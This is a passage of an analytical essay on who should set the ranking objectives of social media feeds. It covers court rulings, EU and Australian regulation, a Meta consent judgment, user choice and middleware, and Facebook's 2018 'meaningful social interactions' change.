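Companies now make these value judgments, and people who defend their authority to do so usually compare a feed to a newspaper. An editor decides what goes on the front page without asking the government or taking a vote of readers, and readers who dislike one paper's choices can buy another. A free society lets editors make bad choices because a state that could correct their judgment could also silence criticism of itself.

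The US Supreme Court considered this comparison in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Texas had barred the largest platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida had limited how platforms could treat political candidates and news organisations. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged both laws as violations of the First Amendment.

The Court sent both cases back without deciding whether either law was constitutional, because the lower courts had looked mainly at feeds such as Facebook's and had not worked out how the laws applied to everything else they might cover, such as direct messages. In guidance for those courts, Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression when it compiles other people's posts according to its own standards, and that a state may not override those standards to improve the balance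 of opinion. Three justices agreed with the outcome but regarded this guidance as non-binding.

Kagan did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave, without regard to content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that a feed which automatically shows people whatever they seem likely to enjoy might not be expressive. This distinction could give a platform that ranks for civility or reliable news a stronger constitutional claim than one that ranks purely by predicted clicks, though most large platforms do some of both.

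If a platform's recommendations count as its own editorial speech, the platform can also be held liable for them. In August 2024, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia relied on *Moody* when it let a mother sue TikTok over the death of her ten-year-old daughter, who had copied a dangerous "challenge" that the app recommended. The judges reasoned that if TikTok's recommendations are its own speech, they are not covered by a law that protects companies from liability for other people's speech.

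Even if a company won completely in court, the victory would establish only that the state may not make these choices for it. The company could still choose wrongly, just as parents who have a right to raise their children without much interference still do wrong if they abuse that right. Lazar holds that power over communication is justified only if the right people use it for the right ends and in the right way. He thinks platforms fail on all three counts, since they mostly pursue returns for their owners and decide in private with little accountability. He also denies that advisory councils and oversight boards have democratic authority.

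The newspaper comparison is also weak because a newspaper's readers can all see and argue about the same front page, while a personalised feed has no front page that outsiders can inspect.

### Letting the public choose

Some reformers would give the choice to the people it affects. One method is a stakeholder panel, whose members represent groups such as users, creators and advertisers. Another is a citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people chosen by lottery hear from experts, discuss a question and make a recommendation. In *Towards Platform Democracy* (2021), Aviv Ovadya, who co-wrote *Bridging Systems*, proposed using such assemblies to govern platforms.

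A lottery reaches people who would never volunteer, and it can include non-users such as the shopkeeper whose stammer became a joke. Assembly members chosen this way don't face re-election or own shares in the company. They couldn't sensibly adjust dozens of weights each week, but they could settle trade-offs that engineers then have to respect. For instance, the five rules in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced affective polarization by an average of 0.027 standard deviations and time on Facebook by an average of 0.37 minutes a day. An assembly could consider whether that reduction in polarization is worth the lost time on the platform.

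A trial outside social media shows how a panel's judgments can become a ranking rule. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that matches donated food with organisations that need it. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each helped build a model of how they thought the charity should choose who gets a donation. For every donation, each model ranked the possible recipients, and software combined the rankings by a Borda count, which gives more points for higher places. The researchers found that participants felt their models represented their beliefs, and that the process made food distribution fairer.

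The same method could rank posts about the night bus. In this invented example, first place earns two points, second place one, and third place none.

| Post | Driver's model | Cleaner's model | Pensioner's model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football clip | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Guide to the plan | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Cleaner's video | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The guide wins, although only the pensioner put it first. If the panel counts the driver's model four times because the town has many more drivers, the football clip wins by eight points to seven. The panel must therefore first decide how much each group counts, which people disagree about.

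Platforms have experimented with public participation, though not in choosing a ranking objective. In December 2022, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries in online groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Afterward, participants were more willing to let platforms use video to catch harassment in members-only spaces, and about four-fifths said that Meta should make decisions this way. The exercise showed that a company can run such discussions on a large scale, but Meta chose the question and did not have to follow the participants' conclusions.

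Facebook had earlier let users vote on policy changes and promised to follow the result if 30 per cent of them took part. In December 2012 about 669,000 people voted on a set of changes, one of which would end such votes, and 88 per cent opposed the changes. Facebook had about a billion users, so turnout was below 0.1 per cent, and the company went ahead. Assemblies avoid the problem of low turnout because a few hundred people chosen by lottery can stand in for the rest, but a company can still set conditions under which it never has to follow their decisions.

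### Risk duties in the European Union

A government can legally require companies to address the risks their feeds create. Under Article 34 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the serious risks their services create at least once a year, including risks to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, minors, and physical and mental well-being. They must consider how their recommender systems contribute to each risk. Under Article 35, they must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks, which may include changing their recommender systems.

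Neither article specifies a ranking objective. A company can choose any objective, provided it deals with the resulting risks. It assesses those risks first, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, then judges whether the company has done enough.

The Commission has issued three preliminary findings about addictive or harmful feeds in 2026. On 6 February, it found that TikTok's design, including its endless supply of new videos, could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

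On 10 July the European Commission reached a similar view of Instagram and Facebook. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) lists the features the Commission investigated as infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and "highly personalised recommender systems". Meta disagreed, saying the findings overlooked steps it had taken to protect teenagers.

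The third finding came on 6 November, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). It concerns people who repeatedly see the same kind of harmful content. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) notes that the finding echoes Amnesty International research, which found that TikTok's feed can lead children who watch videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content. Dittmer wants binding design rules rather than piecemeal fixes.

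All three findings are preliminary, and none carries a penalty yet. PPC Land's *Meta faces 6% turnover fine as EU finds Instagram breach* (2026) reports that Meta can defend itself before the Commission reaches a final decision in the case, which has been open since May 2024. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission's remedy for Meta addresses the ranking objective more directly than the text of the law does. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add real breaks, and make the recommender system "less engagement-oriented". Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis for this remedy contestable and describes the decision as largely strategic and symbolic.

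Meta could halve the weight on comments, add survey predictions, or stop judging feed changes by time spent, and each could count as less engagement-oriented. The Commission has said it wants less focus on engagement, but Meta would still decide what to rank for instead.

### The Meta consent judgment

American states have obtained the most detailed changes so far, through a lawsuit they filed against Meta in October 2023. Their main claims were that Meta had broken state consumer law by designing its apps to hook young people and misleading the public about the risks, and that it had violated the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act by collecting data from children under 13. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* reports that in June 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the claims before trial, finding that the facts about deception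 and harmful design were in dispute.

The trial began in Oakland on 18 August. Eight days later the two sides settled, and the judge entered a consent judgment, which makes the settlement enforceable in court. It covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta denies the allegations and admits no liability.

PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) adds up the payments from the court documents.

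| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ten guaranteed instalments | $11.66 billion |
| States' legal and investigative costs | $0.08 billion |
| Separate complaints about user data shared with third parties | $0.46 billion |
| Guaranteed total | $12.19 billion |
| Ten conditional instalments | $5.02 billion |
| Maximum | $17.21 billion |

Meta's figure of about $18 billion seems to include a separate agreement with Texas, which JURIST puts at more than $1 billion. Meta will pay the states the conditional $5.02 billion only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all come under equivalent time limits and age checks, and the most profitable of them also face payments of a similar size.

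The central term is a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, counted across Meta's apps and all of a teenager's accounts. Meta must also lock them out between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a supervising parent can loosen either limit. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes do not count towards the two hours. Teenagers will also see a notice after 15 minutes of continuous use and a more prominent pause at 60 and 90 minutes.

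If the three rivals adopt equivalent limits, the cap will become one hour per app, the two-hour total will stay the same, and the lockout will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. These stricter limits would extend the commitment from five years to ten.

Other terms require Meta to hide like counts from teenagers by default, stop them using filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and mute their notifications at night and during school hours. Meta must also check users' ages, and within a year its licensed methods must misclassify no more than 3 per cent of 13- to 15-year-olds as adults.

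An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data, systems and staff, apart from legally privileged material. The auditor will report to a bipartisan committee of attorneys general and publish summaries. Meta must supply data on how well the pauses work for teenagers who average more than an hour a day. Private individuals cannot sue to enforce the judgment, but they can still pursue their own claims. Hundreds of school districts and individuals are still suing Meta and other platforms, and Daily Journal reports that the next test trial is due in February 2027.

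The term most relevant to ranking requires Meta to let teenagers choose a non-personalised feed as their default, showing posts from the accounts they follow in chronological order. Meta must offer the switch within ten days of identifying a new teenage account and every 90 days after that, unless the teenager turns the reminders off. It may not preselect either answer. Parents who supervise an account can make the choice themselves, and the teenager then needs their permission to switch back.

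Instagram announced that its first changes will come in December 2026. According to *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026), teenagers will be able to opt out of the recommended feed for the home page, short videos, or both. Those who opt out will still be able to open the recommended feed.

None of these terms sets a goal for ranking the recommended feed. Meta may still predict which posts will hold a teenager's attention and weight those predictions however it likes. It must hide the number of likes from teenagers, but it can still count their likes and train models on them. The judgment bars Meta from using data from children under 13 for "algorithmic optimisation", but this limits the data it can learn from, not the ranking goal.

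The time limit could still affect the objective indirectly. A feed change that would add ten minutes to a teenager's day is worth nothing to Meta if she has already used her two hours, so time spent becomes a less useful launch metric for the heaviest users, though not for someone who spends forty minutes. The exemption for long videos may also give Meta a reason to recommend more of them before a teenager reaches the limit, although it may not suggest them afterward.

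### The danger of governments steering attention

Governments are risky judges of what a feed should promote because they have an interest in what people read about them. Since March 2022, for example, Chinese regulators have required recommendation services to uphold "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy". Officials can use terms this vague against almost any post the government dislikes.

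European law gives officials far less power than that, and companies can challenge the Commission in court. But risks to "civic discourse", one of the categories in Article 34, are harder to define than a two-hour limit. A government could sincerely see an angry campaign against it as such a risk. A company that faces a fine of 6 per cent of its turnover might demote the campaign before anyone ordered it to, and users would never learn why it had disappeared from their feeds. Preliminary findings add to the pressure, because a company may also change its feed to end a case before any court has reviewed it.

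If companies alone make the choice, a platform's owner could steer attention for their own benefit, just as a government could, and users can't vote the owner out. The experiment on X suggests that a company's ranking can change people's political opinions, whether or not anyone intends it to.

The terms of the Meta judgment mostly avoid the problem, because a time limit or a hidden like count applies equally to posts from every political side. They still involve some value judgments. For example, the exemption for long videos treats a 25-minute film as better for a teenager than twenty-five short clips, which reasonable people could dispute. But a judgment about length is much harder to use against the government's critics than a judgment about which posts are good for democracy.

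Governments can also require companies to publish their objectives and test their effects without choosing the objectives themselves. The council that wants to cancel the night bus should not set the weights on the town's feed, because it would then decide how many residents see the cleaner's video. Where a trade-off does need a public decision, an assembly chosen by lottery would have less to gain from the answer than ministers or shareholders.

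## Whether user choice relieves the platform of responsibility

A platform could let each user choose what their feed is ranked for, instead of leaving the decision to engineers, officials or an assembly. One user might choose careful argument and another only football. A company that offered this choice might argue that it is no longer responsible for how its feeds affect people, because users chose them.

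### What users can choose

The smallest choice a user can make is to tap "not interested" on a single post. The platform decides how much weight to give that objection.

Some apps now accept broader requests. Since February 2026, people on Threads, Meta's text app, have been able to change their feed for three days by writing a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of a subject. Instagram shows people the interests its software has inferred and lets them ask for more or less of each, according to Mediaweek's *Instagram unveils game changing algorithm hack for users and brands*. These requests change the subjects in a feed but not the objective used to rank it, so someone who asks for more gardening may still get the gardening videos that are hardest to stop watching.

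Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system without profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. A list of the most popular posts in a country would qualify. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations in their terms and conditions and, if they offer several rankings, to let users switch between them easily from the feed itself. Neither article specifies which version should be the default.

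Australia's parliament passed a law on 25 November 2026 that addresses the default feed. *My feed, My Way*, by Albanese and Wells, describes the government's plan, under which platforms must ask new and existing users whether their default feed should include personalised recommendations or only the friends and creators they follow. The plan is neither opt-in nor opt-out. FBC News' *Choice, not censorship* (2026) reports that the government prefers to call it a "neutral choice". Most experts would have preferred to keep personalised recommendations off until a user asked for them, according to Pearlman's *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (2026).

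Australians do not have this choice yet. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) explains that the vote gave the communications minister power to decide which services must offer it and how the controls must work, and her department is still consulting on the rules. The choice also covers only which accounts the posts come from, so a platform might still rank friends' posts by predicted engagement. The wider law, which requires platforms to reduce foreseeable risks of serious harm, takes effect in a year, but McGuirk's *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports that the opposition leader has promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election.

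Bluesky lets users choose who ranks their feeds. Anyone with the technical skill can run a server that provides a custom feed, selecting posts by whatever rule they like. When a user opens the feed, Bluesky requests a list of posts from the server and displays them in the order the server returns them. A birdwatcher could offer a feed of rare sightings, and a university could offer one ranked for reasoned argument.

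Middleware would extend this arrangement to the dominant platforms. Facebook would keep storing posts and connecting friends, while outside companies or charities competed to filter and rank what people saw. But these platforms can refuse access. In 2021 Facebook banned Louis Barclay, a British developer whose browser extension let people empty their feeds by unfollowing everyone at once. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, sees decentralised networks as a useful live experiment in separating a social network from the ranking of its posts.

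| Kind of choice | What the user decides | What the platform still decides |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" button | Whether to object to a post | How much the objection counts |
| Request in ordinary language | Which subjects to see more or less of | How to rank posts on those subjects |
| Feed without profiling | Whether personal data shapes the feed | Usually the default and the order of posts |
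| Custom feed or middleware | Who ranks the posts | Which posts and data outsiders can use |

### Whether the controls work

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's controls in *Does This Button Work?* (2022). It recruited 22,722 volunteers, who used a browser extension that added a button for rejecting a video. Pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the volunteer's group, or nothing for the control group. Mozilla then compared how often YouTube later recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

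| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Even the most effective control left more than half of the unwanted recommendations in place. YouTube replied that it does not intend its controls to block whole topics or viewpoints, because this could create echo chambers. That aim is reasonable, but it means that the "not interested" button is not designed for users who want to avoid a whole topic.

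People also rarely use such buttons, as Facebook's figures on negative reactions showed. Low use is hard to interpret, since some people like their feeds, some don't know about the buttons, and others have tried them and given up. Australia's communications minister, Anika Wells, expects many people to keep personalised recommendations because they find them enjoyable or useful, according to Nukta's *Australia introduces digital duty of care bill*.

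A choice between whole algorithms is useful only if people can tell which one serves them better. Schleef (2026) tested this in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* with 284 Americans, using lotteries instead of posts. Each lottery could pay $0, $5 or $10, with different odds. He first measured how much risk each person liked, to estimate what each lottery was worth to them. One algorithm ranked lotteries by that estimate alone, while the other also favoured lotteries that cost the imaginary platform less.

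Participants chose from ten lists ranked by each algorithm. They knew that there were two algorithms but not how they differed. With the self-interested algorithm, they chose lotteries worth $0.57 less to them on average. They noticed some difference, since they took the top item 21 per cent of the time with this algorithm and 45 per cent with the other. Schleef then gave them a dollar, which they could spend to improve their chances of having a particular algorithm for the last ten rounds. On average they paid 14 cents for the one that served them better, but how much a person paid was almost unrelated to how much they had gained from it.

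This is weaker evidence against user choice than it may seem. Schleef priced the better algorithm above the extra money it could earn people, so a perfectly calculating person would never have paid for it, however much it helped her. People who paid were responding to something else, perhaps a general impression that one list was easier to use. Seeing twenty lists of lotteries is also not much like spending months on a social network, where people can read reviews or ask friends. The experiment still gives a reason to doubt that people will find the best feed just by trying several, because a feed's effects on sleep or politics are harder to notice than a poor lottery.

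### The argument from choice

The claim that choice relieves the platform of responsibility depends on three premises:

1. Users can choose their feeds freely and knowingly.
2. Whoever chooses a feed freely and knowingly accepts its effects.
3. A platform does not have to answer for effects that its users accept.

If all three are true, a platform that offers a proper choice is not responsible for the effects of its feeds. People accept a similar argument about climbing gyms. A gym that explains the risks and maintains its ropes is not usually to blame when an adult climber sprains an ankle.

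### Whether the choice is free and informed

Many people keep whatever setting they find, so the default can determine what they see. Suppose that of 1,000 people who join a platform, 300 want personalised recommendations, 200 want only the accounts they follow, and 500 will keep the default. If recommendations are the default, 800 people get them, compared with 300 if followed accounts are the default. Everyone is free to switch in both cases, but it would be misleading to say that 800 people chose recommendations.

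Asking users to choose a feed, with no option preselected, gives better evidence of what they want than a default setting does, because people who would have left the default in place have to answer. The wording can still influence them, since "Keep my feed interesting" and "Let the app track my interests" could describe the same option. The platform also has to respect the answer. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users to the profiled feed after they had chosen another one on Facebook or Instagram.

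A user's choice of feed shows only which of the company's options she prefers, so a mediocre feed can look popular when there is only one alternative. Someone who prefers the engagement-ranked feed to a chronological one has not rejected a feed ranked for what she would want on reflection, because nobody offered her one. Twitter, for instance, never offered the feed that Milli's team built from Twitter users' own answers.

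The feed may also have shaped the preferences behind users' choices. Lazar cites this as a reason not to give those preferences too much weight. Friends, schools and newspapers shape preferences too, so the feed's influence can't be a reason to ignore them altogether. That influence matters more when the company that shaped a preference profits from it and then cites it as a defence.

Leaving the platform is a limited alternative. Lazar points out that once most people use a network, someone who refuses to join loses access to it without gaining another public forum. Custom feeds and middleware are better alternatives because a person can change the ranking and stay connected to her friends. The premise that users make a free and informed choice is therefore false for most feeds today, but better design could make it more accurate.

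### Whether choosing a feed means accepting its effects

Even a free and informed choice may go against the chooser's own judgment. Anna, who scrolls for an hour in bed and regrets it in the morning, could know how her feed works and still choose it every night. She bears some responsibility for her tiredness, but her choice doesn't excuse a company that studied people like her and made the feed harder to put down. Similarly, a council may be at fault for not gritting an icy road even if drivers know the risk.

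A defender can reply that Anna could decide at noon to set a limit that she cannot easily lift at night. If the platform offers a limit that works and she declines it after thinking it over, her complaint is much weaker. This reply holds only if the platform offers such a limit and does not undermine it with notifications.

People also cannot accept effects that nobody has described to them. A company can change its ranking weights after someone has chosen a feed, as X did several times in the autumn of 2026. If Anna chose "recommended for you" in January, she agreed only to a label, and by December the feed under that label may show quite different posts. A custom feed with a published rule gives her something more definite to accept, as long as its operator tells her when the rule changes.

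Children and teenagers are a clearer exception. Laws commonly limit the contracts that minors can make because adults don't expect them to foresee the consequences, and the Meta consent judgment imposes time limits on teenagers instead of letting them decide. Australia's plan treats 16- and 17-year-olds as partly able to decide. They can have accounts and choose a default feed, but platforms must still protect everyone under 18 from addictive features and content that encourages eating disorders. A platform could not defend itself by showing that a 16-year-old had chosen the recommended feed.

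Adults sometimes need protection too, though the charge of paternalism is more serious in their case. A gambler in relapse and a retired accountant who enjoys reading the odds may both choose to ask for betting tips, and their requests may look identical. Refusing both would wrong the accountant, but granting both would harm the gambler, so the platform's duty depends partly on what it knows or could easily find out about each user.

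### A thousand harmless acts

A more basic flaw in the premise that a platform need not answer for effects its users accept is that users can accept those effects only for themselves. If neighbours share clips of a shopkeeper's stammer on an app he has never opened, their choice of feeds gives him no reason to withdraw his complaint, even if they fully understood the ranking rules.

It can be hard to say who is to blame, because each neighbour may have done very little. Lazar illustrates this with two imaginary cases inspired by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In both, a man is trapped in a tank, and each of 1,000 people can press a button that may bring them a reward.

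In the first case, each press has a one-in-1,000 chance of flipping a switch that fills the tank and drowns the man. If everyone presses, the chance that he drowns is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63

Almost every press had no effect, but each one put him at risk. Lazar calls this a stochastic harm, meaning one that involves chance. His online example is radicalisation. A single post is very unlikely to radicalise a given reader, but thousands of posts shown to millions of readers will probably radicalise someone.

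In the second case, each press pours one litre of water into the tank, and the man drowns if the tank holds more than 700 litres. If everyone presses, he is certain to drown, but no individual press changes the outcome, because the other 999 litres would have drowned him anyway. Lazar calls this a collective harm. A single like on a clip of the shopkeeper means almost nothing, but 10,000 likes show him that the whole town finds him ridiculous.

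Lazar compares the platform to the tank because both combine separate acts into one harm. This understates the company's responsibility. The company decides to display the number of likes and to show a clip to more people as the likes accumulate, so it is more like whoever built the tank and connected the buttons to it.

He thinks platforms should filter such posts so that fewer people see them, but should not ban the people who press the buttons, since none of them has done enough to deserve it. In the first case, stopping 300 of the 1,000 presses lowers the man's risk only from 63 to 50 per cent. In the second, it keeps the water at 700 litres and saves him. Slowing a post's spread might therefore prevent some collective harms entirely, while each reduction in spread makes a stochastic harm less likely but does not eliminate the risk.

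The cases assume that the contributions are harmful in total and that the platform can recognise them. Likes on a true report about a corrupt mayor can also be very unpleasant for the mayor in total. A rule that limited all large-scale criticism would protect the mayor as well as the shopkeeper. The platform therefore has to judge what the criticism is about and how much power its target has, which is the kind of value judgment that user choice was supposed to let it avoid.

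Some goods also exist only if enough people share them. In the earlier unsafe-water example, 80 residents had to see a warning before they would force the council to repair the pipes. Suppose the town has 100 residents and 40 choose feeds without local news. At most 60 now see the warning, and the pipes stay broken. The 40 may have chosen sensibly for themselves, but the 60 who wanted local news also lose, and they can't fix this by changing their own settings. For this reason, Lazar doubts that consumer choice can solve collective action problems.

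### Students who would pay for everyone to leave

A person can even choose to use a platform while wishing that it did not exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied this in experiments with American college students, who had a financial incentive to answer honestly. The experiments measured how much four weeks of TikTok were worth to the students under different conditions. A later summary, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), gives the average amounts.

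| What the researchers valued | Average amount |
|---|---|
| Own access to TikTok, with other students still using it | Would pay $55 |
| Own access, with fewer users on campus | Would pay $39 |
| Everyone on campus leaving, including oneself (TikTok users only) | Would pay $24 |
| The same, with students who did not use TikTok included in the average | Would pay $43 |

The first and third amounts are consistent because they compare different situations. An average user is $24 worse off when everyone on campus uses TikTok than when no one does. If she then gives it up alone, she loses a further $55, which leaves her $79 worse off than if no one used it. She therefore keeps using it, even though she would pay for everyone to be off it. The $79 is only a rough figure because it combines answers to different questions as if they were on one scale.

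Instagram showed the same pattern. In an earlier version of the study, whose TikTok amounts were somewhat different, users would have had to be paid $47 to give up Instagram alone but would have paid $10 for everyone to leave. The Becker Friedman Institute's *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* reports that, in that version, students without accounts would have paid $67 for others to leave TikTok and $39 for others to leave Instagram.

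The researchers asked students why they used a platform they wished did not exist, and the most common reason was fear of missing out. This makes use of a platform weaker evidence that people accept it. It also supports the point that non-users seem to be worse off when everyone around them joins. Bursztyn and colleagues note that a company can raise demand by making it more unpleasant not to use its product, for example with features that widen the gap between people with accounts and people without. They think regulators have particularly good reason to restrict such features.

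The experiment provides less evidence about ranking, because students answered questions about losing the whole platform for four weeks. They might have answered differently if they could have kept TikTok with a better feed. College students also live unusually close together and may fear being left out more than other people do. But a choice of feeds would not free a student from this trap, because her friends would still be on the app and she would still miss out if she left.

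### What choice protects

Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford, and his colleagues proposed middleware in *Middleware for Dominant Digital Platforms* (2020) because they worry that a few companies can decide which political speech reaches a large audience, whether or not they have abused this power so far. Fukuyama compares the power to a loaded gun left on a table. Even if the person sitting there now can be trusted, a democracy should not depend on the next person being trustworthy too.

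Other remedies would keep power over what people see concentrated. If a court split Facebook into several companies, people would probably gather on one of them again because their friends were there. If a government told Facebook what to promote, the government would hold the power instead. Middleware would divide the power among many rankers, so a ranker's owner who wanted to favour a candidate could influence only the people who had chosen that feed, and they could switch to another without losing contact with their friends.

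Choice also lets people disagree about what a feed should be for. An assembly has to find one answer for a whole town, including the residents who voted against it. With custom feeds, one resident can have a feed ranked for deliberation while her neighbour has one ranked for humour. Neither has to persuade the other, and no employee has to decide whose preference is better. A badly designed feed also does less harm, because it affects its own subscribers instead of everyone on the platform.

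The evidence that people judge algorithms poorly does not defeat this argument. Most people can't assess a medicine's chemistry either, but they can choose a doctor or rely on a testing agency. Similarly, a reader might choose a feed from a newspaper, union or church she already trusts, which is help that participants in Schleef's experiment did not have.

Middleware has practical problems. Daphne Keller, a Stanford legal scholar who is sympathetic to the idea, points out that each ranker would have to assess enormous numbers of posts, often in many languages, and that someone has to pay for this work. Rankers that sold advertising might go back to maximising engagement. If only two or three large rankers could afford to operate, much of the concentrated power would return. A person's friends might also not want her chosen ranker to read the posts they shared only with her.

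Fukuyama and Lazar disagree mainly about which danger is worse. Lazar wants someone to be able to direct shared attention, because otherwise the public may not notice an abuse of power in time, while Fukuyama wants nobody to have that ability, because whoever has it may be the abuser. A compromise would let users choose their rankers but require every ranker to carry a few kinds of post, such as warnings about unsafe water. Keeping the list short and specific would make it harder for a government to misuse.

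### An adult who picks an outrage feed

Walter reads about politics every evening. He subscribes to a custom feed that openly ranks posts by how angry they will make him at the other party. He has tried calmer feeds and found them dull. He knows the anger keeps him awake, but after thinking about it, he believes it also keeps him voting and donating.

The defence of choice is strong as far as Walter himself is concerned, because no default steered him, he understands the rule, and he endorses his choice on reflection. A platform that replaced his feed with a calmer one for his own good would be treating him as a child. It might also be wrong about what is good for him, since anger has brought many people into campaigns they were later proud of.

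But Walter's feed also affects people who never chose it. Suppose it shows all 10,000 of its subscribers a clip of a local election official making a mistake, and each subscriber has a one-in-10,000 chance of sending her a threat. The chance that she receives at least one is about 63 per cent. Walter sends no threats and can fairly say that he is not to blame for a stranger's. The official can still ask why the software showed the clip to 10,000 people selected for their interest in angry content.

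Spreading power across many feeds does not necessarily help her. If ten outrage feeds with 1,000 subscribers each show the same clip, each creates a risk of only about 10 per cent, but the combined risk is still 63 per cent. The operators are then in the same position as the people with the buttons, and each can say that his own contribution was small. The platform may be the only party that can see the total.

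This does not mean the platform should abolish the outrage feed. Some criticism of the public official may be fair, and the person who sends a threat bears the most blame for it. The platform could take narrower steps, such as slowing the clip's spread across all feeds once threats begin and not counting outrage subscribers' reactions when it ranks posts for everyone else. Walter's choice gives him a strong claim over what he sees, but that claim does not extend to having his anger determine what his neighbours see.

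### Removed, reduced or relocated

A user's choice of feed can remove the platform's responsibility for an effect only if the effect falls on that user, and the user is an adult, understands the feed's rule and has a reasonable alternative. Walter's lost sleep probably meets these conditions. The official's fear does not, and neither does the harm to a teenager who was asked to tick a box.

The claim that choice reduces responsibility is easier to defend. Lazar accepts that people give a platform some authority over them when they agree to reasonable rules. An American appeals court that let a mother sue TikTok over her daughter's death suggested that the company might have looked more like a mere repository of other people's videos if the girl had found the "challenge" by searching for it. By the same reasoning, a platform is less responsible for a feed that someone sought out than for one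 it chose for them. How much less depends on the default and the other options, both of which the platform usually controls.

Middleware mostly shifts responsibility to whoever operates the feed. The operator of Walter's feed wrote the rule that finds the angriest posts, so he should answer for much of what the rule does. The platform is still responsible for what only it can do, such as limiting a post's total spread or removing an operator who helps people find the official's home address. If the law held the platform fully responsible for every outside feed, the platform would have good reason to ban them all, which would leave it with the power that middleware was meant to disperse.

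Australia's law lets users choose their feed, but companies owe them a duty of care whichever feed they pick. The duty is meant to shift the burden of safety from users to companies, according to *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (Office of Impact Analysis, 2026). A company that breaches it faces a fine of up to A$109.2 million or 5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Individuals will also be able to sue, a right the Greens won in return for their votes, according to *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026).

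The duty leaves a gap in the protection of shared goods. An Australian university's analysis of the September draft (UTS, 2026) found little to suggest that the duty would in practice cover risks to democracy, elections or media freedom, which European law covers. The draft defined safety in terms of harmful content and conduct, but a feed with neither can still leave a town's residents unaware of their council's decisions.

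## Why a deployed objective is hard to change

Under Australia's duty of care, companies will have to reduce foreseeable harm, but they will still choose what to rank for. A company that wanted to replace engagement would need a measure of its new aim, and people who post would soon learn to score well on that measure. Its experiments might miss the most important effects, and its managers might reject a good change because the company lost users or income. Facebook ran into all of these problems after it changed its objective in 2018. Internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021 give an unusually full account of what happened.

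### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, changed his product managers' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that he cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook and presented the change as a sacrifice.

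The company also acted because its staff feared that users might eventually leave. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years, though staff never fully worked out why.

Facebook built the first version of its new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), in just over a month. Its weights reflected both what people valued and what would get them to post more. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz, 2021) describes how staff asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Staff also studied experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and predicted how many more posts people would write as a result.

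| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Comment, message or reshare with at least about five different words | 30 |

Facebook multiplied an interaction's points by 0.5 if the two people were connected only through a group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. A six-word insult from a stranger was therefore worth 9 points, compared with 1 for a friend's like. Jenna Burrell, of the research organisation Data & Society, pointed out that the documents did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

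The change mostly worked by the company's measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that the fall in comments had slowed and that the number of daily users had mostly improved. People saw more from close friends, which they found more meaningful. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, but according to a 2019 internal note cited by Metz, people spent longer looking at the News Feed. Both could be true, because the first figure covers all of Facebook and the second covers only the News Feed.

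But when data scientists surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had declined. Publishers lost readers, as Facebook had warned in the announcement quoted by Nieman Lab (2018). From the second half of 2017 to the first half of 2018, traffic fell by 12 per cent at ABC News, 13 per cent at BuzzFeed, 46 per cent at Breitbart and 53 per cent at Topix, a site known for local forums.

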